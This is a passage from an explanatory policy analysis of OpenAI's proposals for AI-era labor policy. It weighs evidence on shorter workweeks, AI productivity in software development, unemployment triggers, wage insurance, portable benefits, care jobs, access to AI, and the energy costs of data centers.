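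The journal had rejected the first version in March 2024. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* shows that three of the four referees objected to the lack of a control group. The researchers then added 12 companies that had attended an information session about the trials but not joined. Hours at those companies hardly changed over six months and well-being did not improve, which makes it less likely that employees in the trials would have felt better without them. A referee replied that the control group was still very small, at about a tenth of the participants, and that the researchers had surveyed it later than most of the trial companies.

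The same referee raised two problems that matter for OpenAI's plan. One is that employees who hope to keep a free day have a reason to give positive answers. The referee also seriously doubted that "working smarter" could make up for eight lost hours, especially in jobs such as health care, and asked whether companies had hired extra people. The study is good evidence that many people feel better on a shorter week, but it is not designed to show whether they produce as much.

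These trials also did not test whether AI could make up for the shorter hours. The organizations in the six-country study reorganized their work to be more efficient before the trial began. If an employer introduces AI, reorganizes work and cuts hours at the same time, it won't know which change kept output up. A better pilot would randomly assign teams to get AI, a shorter week, both or neither. That may be hard to arrange, since Fan and colleagues told the referees that it was extremely difficult to find companies willing to assign staff at random.

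### Where the time has gone so far

Software is the best place to look for larger gains, because programmers use AI heavily and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within a year. The target was measured in merged pull requests, or proposed code changes that the company has accepted.

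The company reached its target in ten months. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise would have happened anyway or had causes that affected everyone at the company, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers there in the same months. They put AI's contribution at 46 percent. If pull requests were a perfect measure of output, these developers could have matched their old output in about 27 hours a week.

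Instead they worked slightly more. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. These figures may exaggerate the change, because each extra pull request leaves another timestamp. But there is no sign that the company used any of its gain to give developers time off, and its target gave managers no reason to do so.

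The 46 percent estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two more conservative methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 to 18 percent, with weak statistical support. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. A 14 percent gain would allow a 35-hour week without reducing output. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so most employers should expect smaller gains.

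Monthly spending on the main coding tool also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of more than $10,000 a year. If AI adds 10 percent to the cost of employing someone, a company needs 37.5 percent more output per hour, rather than 25 percent, to move to a 32-hour week without raising its cost per unit.

Some of the extra work fell to code reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, so quality may have held up. Still, a four-day-week pilot could look successful when it isn't, because staff can maintain the output managers measure by spending less time on unmeasured checks.

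The choice of measure can determine the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar users from a year earlier. The second column below gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. The third gives the working week that would produce the old output, assuming developers worked 40 hours a week both before and after adopting the tools.

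| Measure of output | With AI, as a multiple of before | Hours needed for the old output |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 2 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 14 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 16 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 27 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 | 31 |

By the last measure, the productivity gain from AI would be barely enough to make up for the hours lost in a 32-hour week, while by the first, developers could finish a week's work in one morning. The benefit to users may be smaller still. Demirer and colleagues checked four app marketplaces and found that more new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

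The gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. If an employee spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours reviewing and releasing it, cutting the writing time to zero could at most double output, and only if the employee spent all 40 hours reviewing and releasing. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, so more code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. Better AI reviewers could change this, and the software company's figures suggest they have started to.

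### Why saved time tends to become more output

Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, expects AI to shorten the working week to three and a half days, according to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. At eight hours a day, that is 28 hours, and workers would need to produce 43 percent more per hour to match the output of a 40-hour week. OpenAI is less sure that productivity gains will shorten working hours. In its September paper, it warns that they "may show up as more output rather than fewer hours worked", because cheaper analysis, code and design could lead people to take on more ambitious projects.

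Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, saw this happen at a technology company with 200 employees. Ye spent eight months there, observing work and meetings and conducting more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that work had intensified in three ways. People took on tasks that had belonged to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several jobs going at once, with AI running in the background.

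Often nobody had asked the workers to take on the extra work. Ye found that it felt exciting at first, but that expectations then adjusted and "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who dates the fieldwork to April through December 2025, recognized the pattern from his own work with AI and called the productivity boost "exhausting". The study covered one company and relied on observation and interviews rather than a comparison with similar workers who lacked AI. It explains how work can expand but can't show how common that is.

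In Dillon and colleagues' trial, by contrast, workers kept some of the time they saved. Copilot users spent less time working outside regular hours, and the researchers did not detect a change in the number or kind of tasks they did. This may be because the firms in that trial did not require people to use the tool for particular tasks, whereas the software company had told its developers to double their output. The tools were also very different. Dillon and colleagues cite Danish research that found no measurable effect of chatbots on hours or earnings, which suggests that small time savings often leave the official working week unchanged.

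Employers also have incentives to keep the five-day week. An employment contract usually buys a week of someone's time, so if an employee finishes early, her manager can give her more work. Time saved ten minutes at a time is also hard to turn into a free Friday while customers and colleagues still expect answers that day. American employers typically pay for health insurance per employee, not per hour worked. Five people working 32 hours a week supply the same 160 hours as four working 40, but the employer has to insure one more person.

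A pilot like the one OpenAI suggests could solve part of this problem, because everyone would agree on the free day before AI produced any savings. A team that knows it will have one less workday has a reason to use AI to cut work rather than add more. But the agreement would end with the pilot unless a contract or law made it permanent.

### What could oblige employers to act

After the trials, Icelandic unions won permanent rights to a shorter week. By 2021, 86 percent of the workforce had moved to shorter hours or was gaining the right to do so, according to Autonomy. But the cuts were modest, at 35 minutes a week in the private sector and 65 in the public sector, according to The Conversation, although shift workers could get more. Productivity gains of 1.5 and 2.8 percent, respectively, would offset those cuts. In the United States, only about one worker in ten belongs to a union, so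 most employees could not bargain collectively for even that much.

Some employers will shorten the week by choice. The World Economic Forum reported in October 2025 that 2.7 million people in Britain, almost 11 percent of the workforce, said they worked four days a week. That figure alone doesn't show how many received full pay or how many worked five days' hours in four.

Senator Sanders's Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, introduced in March 2024, would lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years and bar employers from cutting pay to compensate. A worker who earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week would earn the same for 32 hours. If her employer still wanted 40, it would owe her time and a half for the other eight, or $375 more. The bill had a Senate hearing but did not come to a vote before that Congress ended.

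OpenAI would have employers prove that output holds before they make the shorter week permanent, while Sanders's bill would raise the cost of a 40-hour week by 37.5 percent whether or not AI had made anyone more productive. That would push employers to find savings, but a restaurant or nursing home that could not find them would have to raise prices, cut services or hire more people. The bill would also do less for many of the people who use AI most, because federal overtime rules exempt many salaried professionals, including many programmers. Their employers could keep them at work for 40 hours or more without extra pay.

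## Automatic safety nets and portable benefits

To support people who lose their jobs, OpenAI proposes that the government first make sure programs such as unemployment insurance, SNAP and Social Security are "fully functional and responsive at scale", in the words of its newsletter. The government would then define extra support that expands when disruption from AI passes a set level: cash, training vouchers and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Congress would not need to pass a new law each time, and the extra support would wind down as the labor market recovered, according to Cabili (2026), in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*.

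Repairing the existing safety net may matter more than adding to it. States run unemployment insurance. According to Anthropic's June policy framework, which covers much of the same ground as OpenAI's paper, many states still use computer systems that were overwhelmed by pandemic claims and took months to deliver emergency extensions (Anthropic, 2026). In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, largely because the state systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's previous wage.

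Unemployment benefits also vary widely by state. In 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks. For someone who had earned $100,000 a year, that is 14 percent of her old pay, and a trigger that doubled the number of weeks would give her only another $3,300. Bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980, according to *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, a brief from the workers' rights group NELP.

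### How a trigger works

A trigger is a rule that starts or stops support when a measurement crosses a set level. Whoever writes one has to choose what to measure, where to set the level, which region or industry it covers, how long the support lasts and what ends it. OpenAI's newsletter does not specify any of these. The United States already uses a trigger in its Extended Benefits program, created in 1970, which adds weeks of unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Another candidate is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 to start payments to households early in a recession.

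| Choice | Extended Benefits (standard version) | Sahm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of insured workers drawing regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks | National unemployment rate, averaged over three months |
| Threshold | 5 percent, and 20 percent above the same weeks of the previous two years | 0.5 points above the lowest such average of the previous 12 months |
| Area | One state | The whole country |
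| Duration | Up to 13 extra weeks per person | For Congress to decide |
| Exit | When the state no longer meets the threshold, after at least 13 weeks | For Congress to decide |

Anthropic points out that Extended Benefits can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it. Part of the problem is that the trigger is based on the number of people on regular benefits. That number leaves out graduates who have never had a job and most freelancers, and it falls when people use up their benefits without finding work. States may add a trigger based on total unemployment, but many have not.

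Both rules also compare current unemployment with the recent past, which suits a recession but not a permanent loss of jobs. If unemployment jumped from 4 to 8 percent and stayed there, the Sahm reading would rise to 4 points. About a year later, the lowest average of the previous 12 months would also be 8 percent, so the reading would return to zero even though unemployment had not fallen. Extended Benefits would have the same problem a little later. If AI displaces people permanently, support should end only when unemployment falls below some fixed level.

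Anthropic prefers fixed levels, with the unemployment rate as its main trigger. It describes three tiers of disruption, at roughly 5 percent, roughly 10 percent and above every historical peak, and places longer unemployment benefits in the 10 percent tier. Taken literally, that is very late, because in the recession that began in December 2007 the monthly rate reached 10 percent only once, in October 2009.

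### Which triggers would have fired by November 2026

Unemployment was 4.2 percent in September 2026, 4.1 percent in October and 4.0 percent in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the official series. The average for the three months is 4.10 percent, and the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months was 4.13 percent. The Sahm reading is the difference, −0.03, so a program triggered at 0.5 would pay nothing. Average unemployment would have to rise to 4.6 percent, or about a million more people out of work, to reach that trigger.

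FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, was 0.53 in July 2024. That reading would have started payments under the rule, although no recession followed. The indicator was 0.43 in November 2025, so a threshold of 0.4 would have started payments again.

A false alarm costs far more if the money goes to everyone than if it goes only to the unemployed. Giving a million unemployed people thirteen extra weeks of benefits at $500 a week would cost $6.5 billion, while sending every American a single $1,000 check would cost $340 billion.

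The unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people in November and by a million over the year. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. If it had stayed at 62.5 percent and all the extra people were looking for jobs, unemployment would be about 5.1 percent, compared with 4.5 percent a year earlier. Many of those people have retired or gone back to school, so 5.1 percent overstates the problem, but a trigger based on the official rate leaves out anyone who gives up looking. Economists drew opposite conclusions from the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because he thinks most people who want a job already have one.

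A trigger based on young workers' employment would give a different result. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

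The thresholds in this table are illustrations, apart from the Sahm rule's 0.5 points and Anthropic's 10 percent unemployment.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Threshold | Does aid flow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | −0.03 points | 0.5 points | No |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 10% | No |
| Jobs in the most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | Up 4% since November 2022 | Any fall | No |
| Jobs held by 22-to-25-year-olds, all occupations | Down 2% since November 2022 | 10% fall | No |
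| Gap for 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations | 19% | 10% | **Yes** |
| The same gap | 19% | 20% | No |

A 10 percent trigger on the gap would have been active since at least July 2025. A 20 percent trigger would still have been inactive in June 2026, but the gap would have passed 20 percent around September if it had kept growing at the previous year's pace.

Writing such a measure into law would be awkward. ADP is a private company, and its clients in the sample are larger than the typical American employer. The researchers have also changed their preferred measure, which is normal in research, but a law that pays out money needs a fixed definition. In 2025 they emphasized a 13 percent decline, adjusted for changes at each company. By the simpler measure they now prefer, the gap at the same date was 15 percent.

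A bigger problem is that some of the aid depends on having had a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and that layoffs play little role. Someone who has never been hired usually has too little work history for unemployment insurance and no previous wage for wage insurance to top up. Of the three kinds of extra support OpenAI lists, only cash and training would reach that person.

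### How much of this is AI?

OpenAI's threshold is for "AI-driven disruption", so someone would also have to estimate how much of the disruption AI caused. The evidence for a large effect across the whole economy is weak. In the ADP sample, total employment grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and it grew even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes studies of Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. According to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, Goldman Sachs estimated this spring that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.16 percentage points in a year, which is about 275,000 people.

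The evidence for a smaller effect on young workers is stronger. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer jobs, and it is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records.

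Earlier recessions are another reason for caution. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government employment records and a measure that also subtracts what happened to older workers. On that measure, young people in exposed industries had fallen about 16 percent behind by the end of 2025. In the same industries, they had fallen about 15 percent behind after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI was available. AI may still be a cause this time, because older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in the earlier recessions but seem not to have done so now. But the earlier declines show that companies also stop hiring young people in these industries for other reasons.

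Meng and Chen also show how fragile a trigger could be. In the government's monthly household survey, they find a shortfall of about 12 percent when they use national totals. When they give every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the shortfall is about 2 percent, which they cannot distinguish from zero. A 10 percent trigger would therefore turn on under the first method but not the second, and few members of Congress would notice the choice of method.

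Together, these studies provide evidence of a modest effect on people starting their careers, but they don't establish how much of it AI caused. They don't support the claim that AI had put large numbers of Americans out of work by late 2026.

### Proving why a job was lost

Trade Adjustment Assistance tied help to the cause of a layoff. Congress created the program to give training and longer benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, and officials had to find that imports or a shift of work abroad had contributed importantly to the layoffs. A worker who lost her job to imports might qualify, while someone who lost a similar job to automation in the same week would not. The program stopped certifying new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

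AI would make such decisions harder, because there are no customs records for software. Companies may also blame AI for layoffs that result from over-hiring, which Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls "AI washing". Several states and members of Congress have proposed making companies disclose AI-related layoffs. That would improve the statistics, but companies would have a reason to slant their answers if the disclosures also determined who got help or who paid for it.

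OpenAI's paper describes temporary help for workers hit by "industry-specific displacement". In *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, the think tank Searchlight worries about that phrase because it recalls the narrow rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Searchlight wants Congress to expand unemployment and re-employment programs for all workers. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a similar case: "We don’t need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Researchers could easily be wrong about whom AI will hurt, and a program for young programmers wouldn't help a 50-year-old accountant.

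The general approach is better for deciding who gets help. An unemployed person needs rent money whatever the reason for her layoff, and paying everyone who qualifies avoids thousands of disputes over that reason. Data on AI would still help governments decide which training to pay for and estimate how long the trouble might last.

### What wage insurance and cash have achieved

The trade program also tested wage insurance. Workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found that people just old enough to qualify went back to work sooner than people slightly too young, and that the government recovered the cost through extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Anthropic cites this study in favor of wage insurance but adds that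 studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

The American result probably would not hold for better-paid professionals. The employee in the tax example lost a $100,000 job and found another at $60,000. Under the old rules she would get nothing, because her new salary is too high. If Congress removed both limits, she would get $20,000 a year for two years.

She and her employer pay a total of $14,200 a year in payroll and income tax on her new job. For the government to break even on tax alone, the insurance would have to get her back to work eight and a half months sooner with the $10,000 cap, or almost three years sooner without it. Savings on unemployment benefits would shorten both periods, while payments to people who would have taken the same job anyway would lengthen them. Wage insurance for professionals may still be worth having, but it would probably cost the government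 more than it brings in.

Anthropic reports that traditional government retraining has had uneven results, while shorter courses that prepare people for jobs with particular employers have raised incomes considerably. A training voucher that people can spend on any course is closer to traditional retraining, unless the government limits it to employer-backed courses.

The best American evidence on cash payments comes from the trial that Altman backed, which the nonprofit OpenResearch ran for three years in Texas and Illinois. It gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen at random and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. All were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes. King's College London's *From innovation to inequality* incorrectly states that 3,000 people got $1,000 a month.

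Eva Vivalt and the other economists who evaluated the trial found that the larger payment led people to work about 1.3 hours less a week and lowered the share in the labor force by 2 percentage points. Not counting the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. Recipients did not find better jobs, and their education and training did not clearly increase, except perhaps among the youngest.

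Payments of $12,000 a year left people roughly $10,500 better off, which makes cash a good way to support someone's income. The payments did much less to move people into new careers, which is a reason not to rely on cash alone. The trial doesn't show how displaced professionals would behave, because most participants had not recently lost a career to automation, and they knew the payments would stop after three years.

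### Marinescu's two-tier design

Ioana Marinescu, who co-wrote the study of Alaska's dividend and employment, had already proposed a similar safety net in *Resilient by Design* (2025). For a temporary disruption, "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. For lasting joblessness, a "Digital Dividend" would pay everyone cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector.

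The main difference from OpenAI's plan is that the dividend would start before anyone needed it. It would be small at first and grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. Paying every American $10 a month would cost about $41 billion a year, a lot for a payment that would hardly change anyone's life. In return, the government would have a tested way of paying everyone, including graduates with no work history, which has some value given the delays of 2020. OpenAI's version costs less until it is needed, but it depends on a new payment system working the first time.

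Marinescu also answers the worry that generous support discourages work. Research suggests that such effects are usually limited, and they matter less when jobs are scarce. If 100 people apply for ten jobs, employers will probably still fill all ten even if 20 applicants stop looking. The weaker part of her plan is the insurance for people "displaced by AI", because officials would again have to decide why each claimant lost their job.

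### Benefits that move with the worker

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so losing a job can mean losing coverage as well as pay. OpenAI wants to separate health care, retirement savings and training from any single job. Retirement accounts already move fairly easily between jobs, but a person who leaves a job generally has to pay the full premium to keep the same health plan.

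Someone still has to pay for portable benefits. In American construction, union plans have long collected a contribution from each employer for every hour worked, and workers keep their coverage as they move from site to site. Hourly contributions would also remove the extra insurance cost that discourages employers from adopting a four-day week.

Recent experiments with portable benefits have mostly concerned gig workers, such as delivery drivers, whom companies treat as independent contractors. In 2024, DoorDash started a pilot in Pennsylvania that put 4 percent of eligible drivers' earnings, before tips, into savings accounts. A 2023 Utah law lets companies contribute to portable plans without the contributions counting as evidence that the worker is an employee. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed federal grants for pilots. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced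 a bill in 2025 that would extend protection like Utah's nationwide.

The dispute centers on that protection. Companies argue that they withhold benefits because a court might treat providing them as a sign of employment. Labor advocates reply that the law would let companies avoid much larger obligations by paying a contribution. A 4 percent contribution on earnings of $30,000 is $1,200. An employer would owe $2,295 in payroll tax on the same earnings, plus premiums for unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, and its employees would be entitled to a minimum wage and usually to overtime pay.

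The advocates have the stronger argument where contributions are voluntary. Contractors generally can't claim regular unemployment insurance, so if portable benefits encouraged companies to replace employees with contractors, fewer people would have the coverage that OpenAI's automatic trigger is supposed to extend. A law requiring the same hourly contribution for employees and contractors would avoid this. OpenAI's short description is compatible with either voluntary contributions or such a law.

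Contributions to a portable benefits account also stop when a worker loses her income. She would keep the balance, but someone else would have to pay her health premiums. The government could pay them while a safety-net trigger was active, which would link two proposals that OpenAI's newsletter lists separately.

### Could care work absorb displaced workers?

OpenAI also wants more jobs in care, education and community services, on the theory that people will still want other people to do this work. Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* offers some support, reporting that an earlier version of the ADP study found steady or rising employment in less exposed jobs such as home health aide. Brookings recommends recruiting millions of people into nursing and the building trades, which are already short of workers.

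Rainey reports that health care added only 17,000 jobs in November 2026, fewer than in previous months. A Sahm-type trigger would take effect once a million more people were unemployed, and at November's pace health care would take five years to hire that many. If unemployment reached 10 percent, about ten million more people would be out of work, and hiring them would take some 17 years even at three times November's pace.

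Net growth understates the number of openings, because employers also replace people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected about 765,000 openings a year for home health and personal care aides. But so many aides leave partly because the work is hard and typically pays around $35,000 a year. The employee who lost a $100,000 job would take a 65 percent pay cut to become an aide.

Higher pay would attract more aides, and the public would bear much of the cost, since Medicaid is the largest payer for long-term care. Raising pay from $35,000 to $60,000 for the more than four million people who already work as aides would cost over $100 billion a year, not counting new hires. Nursing pays better, but it requires years of study and a license, which is more realistic for a 23-year-old who can't find a programming job than for someone ten years from retirement.

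For these reasons, care work could probably absorb a slow displacement of mostly young people if governments paid for the training and wages, but it could not absorb a fast one. Anthropic seems to hold a similar view, since it combines investment in this kind of work with direct income support in its most severe scenario.

OpenAI's "family benefit" would instead pay people for care they already provide at home. Recipients would need neither an employer nor a license, and the benefit would help displaced workers who are looking after a parent or a small child. At $500 a month, paying ten million caregivers would cost $60 billion a year. Each would receive $6,000 a year, a useful supplement but much less than a salary.

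## Access to AI as a basic service

With its "Right to AI", OpenAI wants more people to be able to earn a living by using AI, while wage insurance and care jobs would help those who have already lost work to it. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critical essay published the same day as the proposals, quotes OpenAI as calling access to AI "foundational for participation in the modern economy" and comparing it to campaigns to spread literacy, electricity and the internet. The intended users include workers, small businesses, schools and underserved communities, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026).

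OpenAI's policy chief had proposed the same right eight months earlier in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025). Under that proposal, everyone would get useful, free tools and could switch providers and take their data with them, but the right "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". The April paper's access principle keeps that limit.

OpenAI did not set a price or a budget. Tech Policy Press reports that the paper raises the possibility of public subsidies, and their cost would depend mainly on who gets them. At $20 a month, a subscription for each of 340 million Americans would cost about $82 billion a year. Giving one to each of the 23 million households that used to get federal help with their internet bills would cost about $5.5 billion a year. An AI subsidy could also lapse, as the internet program did when it ran out of money in 2024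 and Congress did not renew it.

The right to access AI still lacks a working definition. In August 2026 OpenAI gave grants to 14 outside projects, two of which concern this right. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, will draft a practical framework, and IMPA, a Brazilian mathematics institute, will study what researchers need besides access and what it costs. Results are due in 2027, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

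### Malta and Singapore

On May 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Malta's government to offer all citizens ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription. Thian explains in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* that people first complete a national online course, then choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot. Quartz (2026) reports that residents also qualify, but everyone needs an account with the country's digital identity system. If 400,000 people finished the course, a year at $20 a month would be worth $96 million at list price, though a government buying in bulk should pay less.

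Singapore planned a shorter offer, under which citizens who take selected AI courses would get six months of premium tools, according to The Star's *Singaporeans to receive free premium AI subscriptions from second half of 2026* (2026). Mothership (2026) calculated that six months of one well-known application would cost S$66 at list price for the cheapest paid tier, S$180 for the next and S$1,800 for the top one (roughly US$50 to US$1,400).

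Both offers end after a fixed time, so they are closer to a long free trial than to a right. After the year, a Maltese user will have to pay, go back to a free version or hope the government renews the deal. The entry conditions may also exclude the people who are furthest behind, since someone who struggles with online forms must first complete an online course.

Any permanent scheme would also need a usage limit. OpenAI wrote in the Malta announcement that people should be able to use intelligence as much as they need, like electricity. But electricity customers pay for every unit, and *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI depends on finite and unevenly distributed energy. The size of the free allowance would determine whether someone could run a business on it or only ask a few questions a day.

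### A say at work and help with starting a business

Most people who use AI at work don't choose how their employer deploys it. OpenAI therefore wants workers to have "a formal way to collaborate with management", so they can steer AI toward dangerous, repetitive or exhausting tasks. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* objects that people mostly fear AI taking over work they value and do well. Workers would need bargaining power to prevent that, but OpenAI's paper does not mention collective bargaining.

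Ways of giving workers a say in workplace technology differ in practice by whether workers can refuse it. In Germany, an elected works council can block software that monitors employees until the council and employer agree or an arbitration panel decides. Hollywood writers' 2023 contract bars studios from requiring them to use AI. OpenAI's wording would allow arrangements like these, but it would also allow a committee whose advice managers can ignore. In American workplaces without a union, such a committee could violate a 1935 law that bars employers from controlling worker organizations that deal with them over working conditions. The law includes this ban because companies had used such organizations to keep unions out.

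OpenAI suggests helping people who want or need to leave their jobs become "AI-first entrepreneurs". AI would handle the overhead of a small firm, and the founder would get a "startup-in-a-box" with model contracts and a shared back office. The money would come from micro-grants or revenue-based financing, in which the investor takes a share of sales until the founder has repaid a fixed total. For example, a founder who received $10,000, owed $13,000 and paid 6 percent of sales would clear the debt in about three and a half years if she sold $5,000 a month. She would pay nothing in a month without sales, which makes this safer for her than an ordinary loan.

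Tech Policy Press calls the idea a product pitch because the section gives government no stated role. There is also little evidence that access to AI would replace many lost jobs. OpenAI reported in September that at least four million Americans had been running, starting or planning businesses with help from ChatGPT, but planning a business is easy and brings in no income. OpenAI also pointed out that business applications have increased since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, but the larger increase came earlier, from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021. A customer-service agent who loses her job to AI would also be competing with everyone else who has the same cheap tools. In app marketplaces, the many new AI-assisted products have not raised total use.

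### Power lines and household bills

OpenAI links the price of AI access to the price of electricity. In a September 2025 paper on infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) wrote that access to AI should be a right and that "widespread access demands real infrastructure". That October, OpenAI (2025) urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new energy a year, with each gigawatt about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a December filing to federal energy regulators, OpenAI (2025) predicted that the cost of AI would "converge to the cost of energy".

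Access to AI as a basic service is a long way off at current prices. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate program covers nearly 10 gigawatts of data centers, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, which is $5 billion a year over ten years. Running one gigawatt nonstop for a year takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which cost about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Electricity is therefore about 12 percent of the total annual cost, and halving its price would make AI only about 6 percent cheaper to supply. More power lines would help mainly by letting companies open data centers sooner.

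The April paper proposes financing energy projects through investment credits, flexible subsidies or public equity stakes, and giving the federal government a narrow power to speed up transmission projects between regions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) adds that utilities would get easier access to advanced conductors, which are cables that carry more power than ordinary ones of the same size.

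OpenAI also wants data centers to "pay their own way" on energy so that households do not subsidize them. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, Nemitz (2026) calls this passage reasonable and even welcome. OpenAI had made the same promise for its Stargate sites in January, when Bloomberg reported that many details were unclear (*OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites*, 2026). The clearest example was in Wisconsin, where OpenAI said its partners would cover 100 percent of the investment in new energy infrastructure, according to Bisnow.

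Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for a data center and plans to recover it over 20 years at $50 million a year, ignoring interest. If the data center closes after eight years, other customers must pay the remaining $600 million, or $600 per household if there are a million households. State regulators can prevent this with a large-load tariff, a set of rates for very big users that may include minimum payments and exit fees. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported requiring states to create such tariffs, a firmer position than a voluntary promise.

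Even with a tariff, households may still bear part of the cost. Where utilities buy power on a wholesale market, a large new customer can raise the price for everyone. If the price rises by $5 per megawatt-hour, a household that uses ten megawatt-hours a year could pay $50 more, even though the data center pays its own bill in full. Only extra supply would prevent that. If the subsidies OpenAI suggests finance that supply, households still pay for it through their taxes.

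It is hard to tell how much of this is already happening. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), research supported by Google's charitable arm, reports that residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, for several regional reasons and not because of demand alone. AI Now Institute's *Ratepayer Protections* attributes higher bills directly to data centers and notes that the industry fought cost rules in Georgia and Ohio. Both can be right, because prices can have many causes nationally even if some utility customers are paying for a particular company's power line.

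Checking whether the promise is kept at a particular site requires data about that site. Nemitz objects that the April paper does not require disclosure of energy use, and that Microsoft helped secure an EU rule keeping figures for individual data centers confidential. OpenAI's June agenda supports transparency about electricity and water, but it makes exceptions for commercially sensitive information, which would keep the same figures confidential if interpreted broadly.

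### From access to the "conversion gap"

OpenAI concedes in *The Participation Economy*, its September 2 paper for G20 ministers, that access alone will not spread the gains from AI. It describes three stages: what models can do, who can use them, and who can turn that use into economic value. The "conversion gap" is the inequality at the last stage between people, firms or countries that get useful work out of AI and those that don't.

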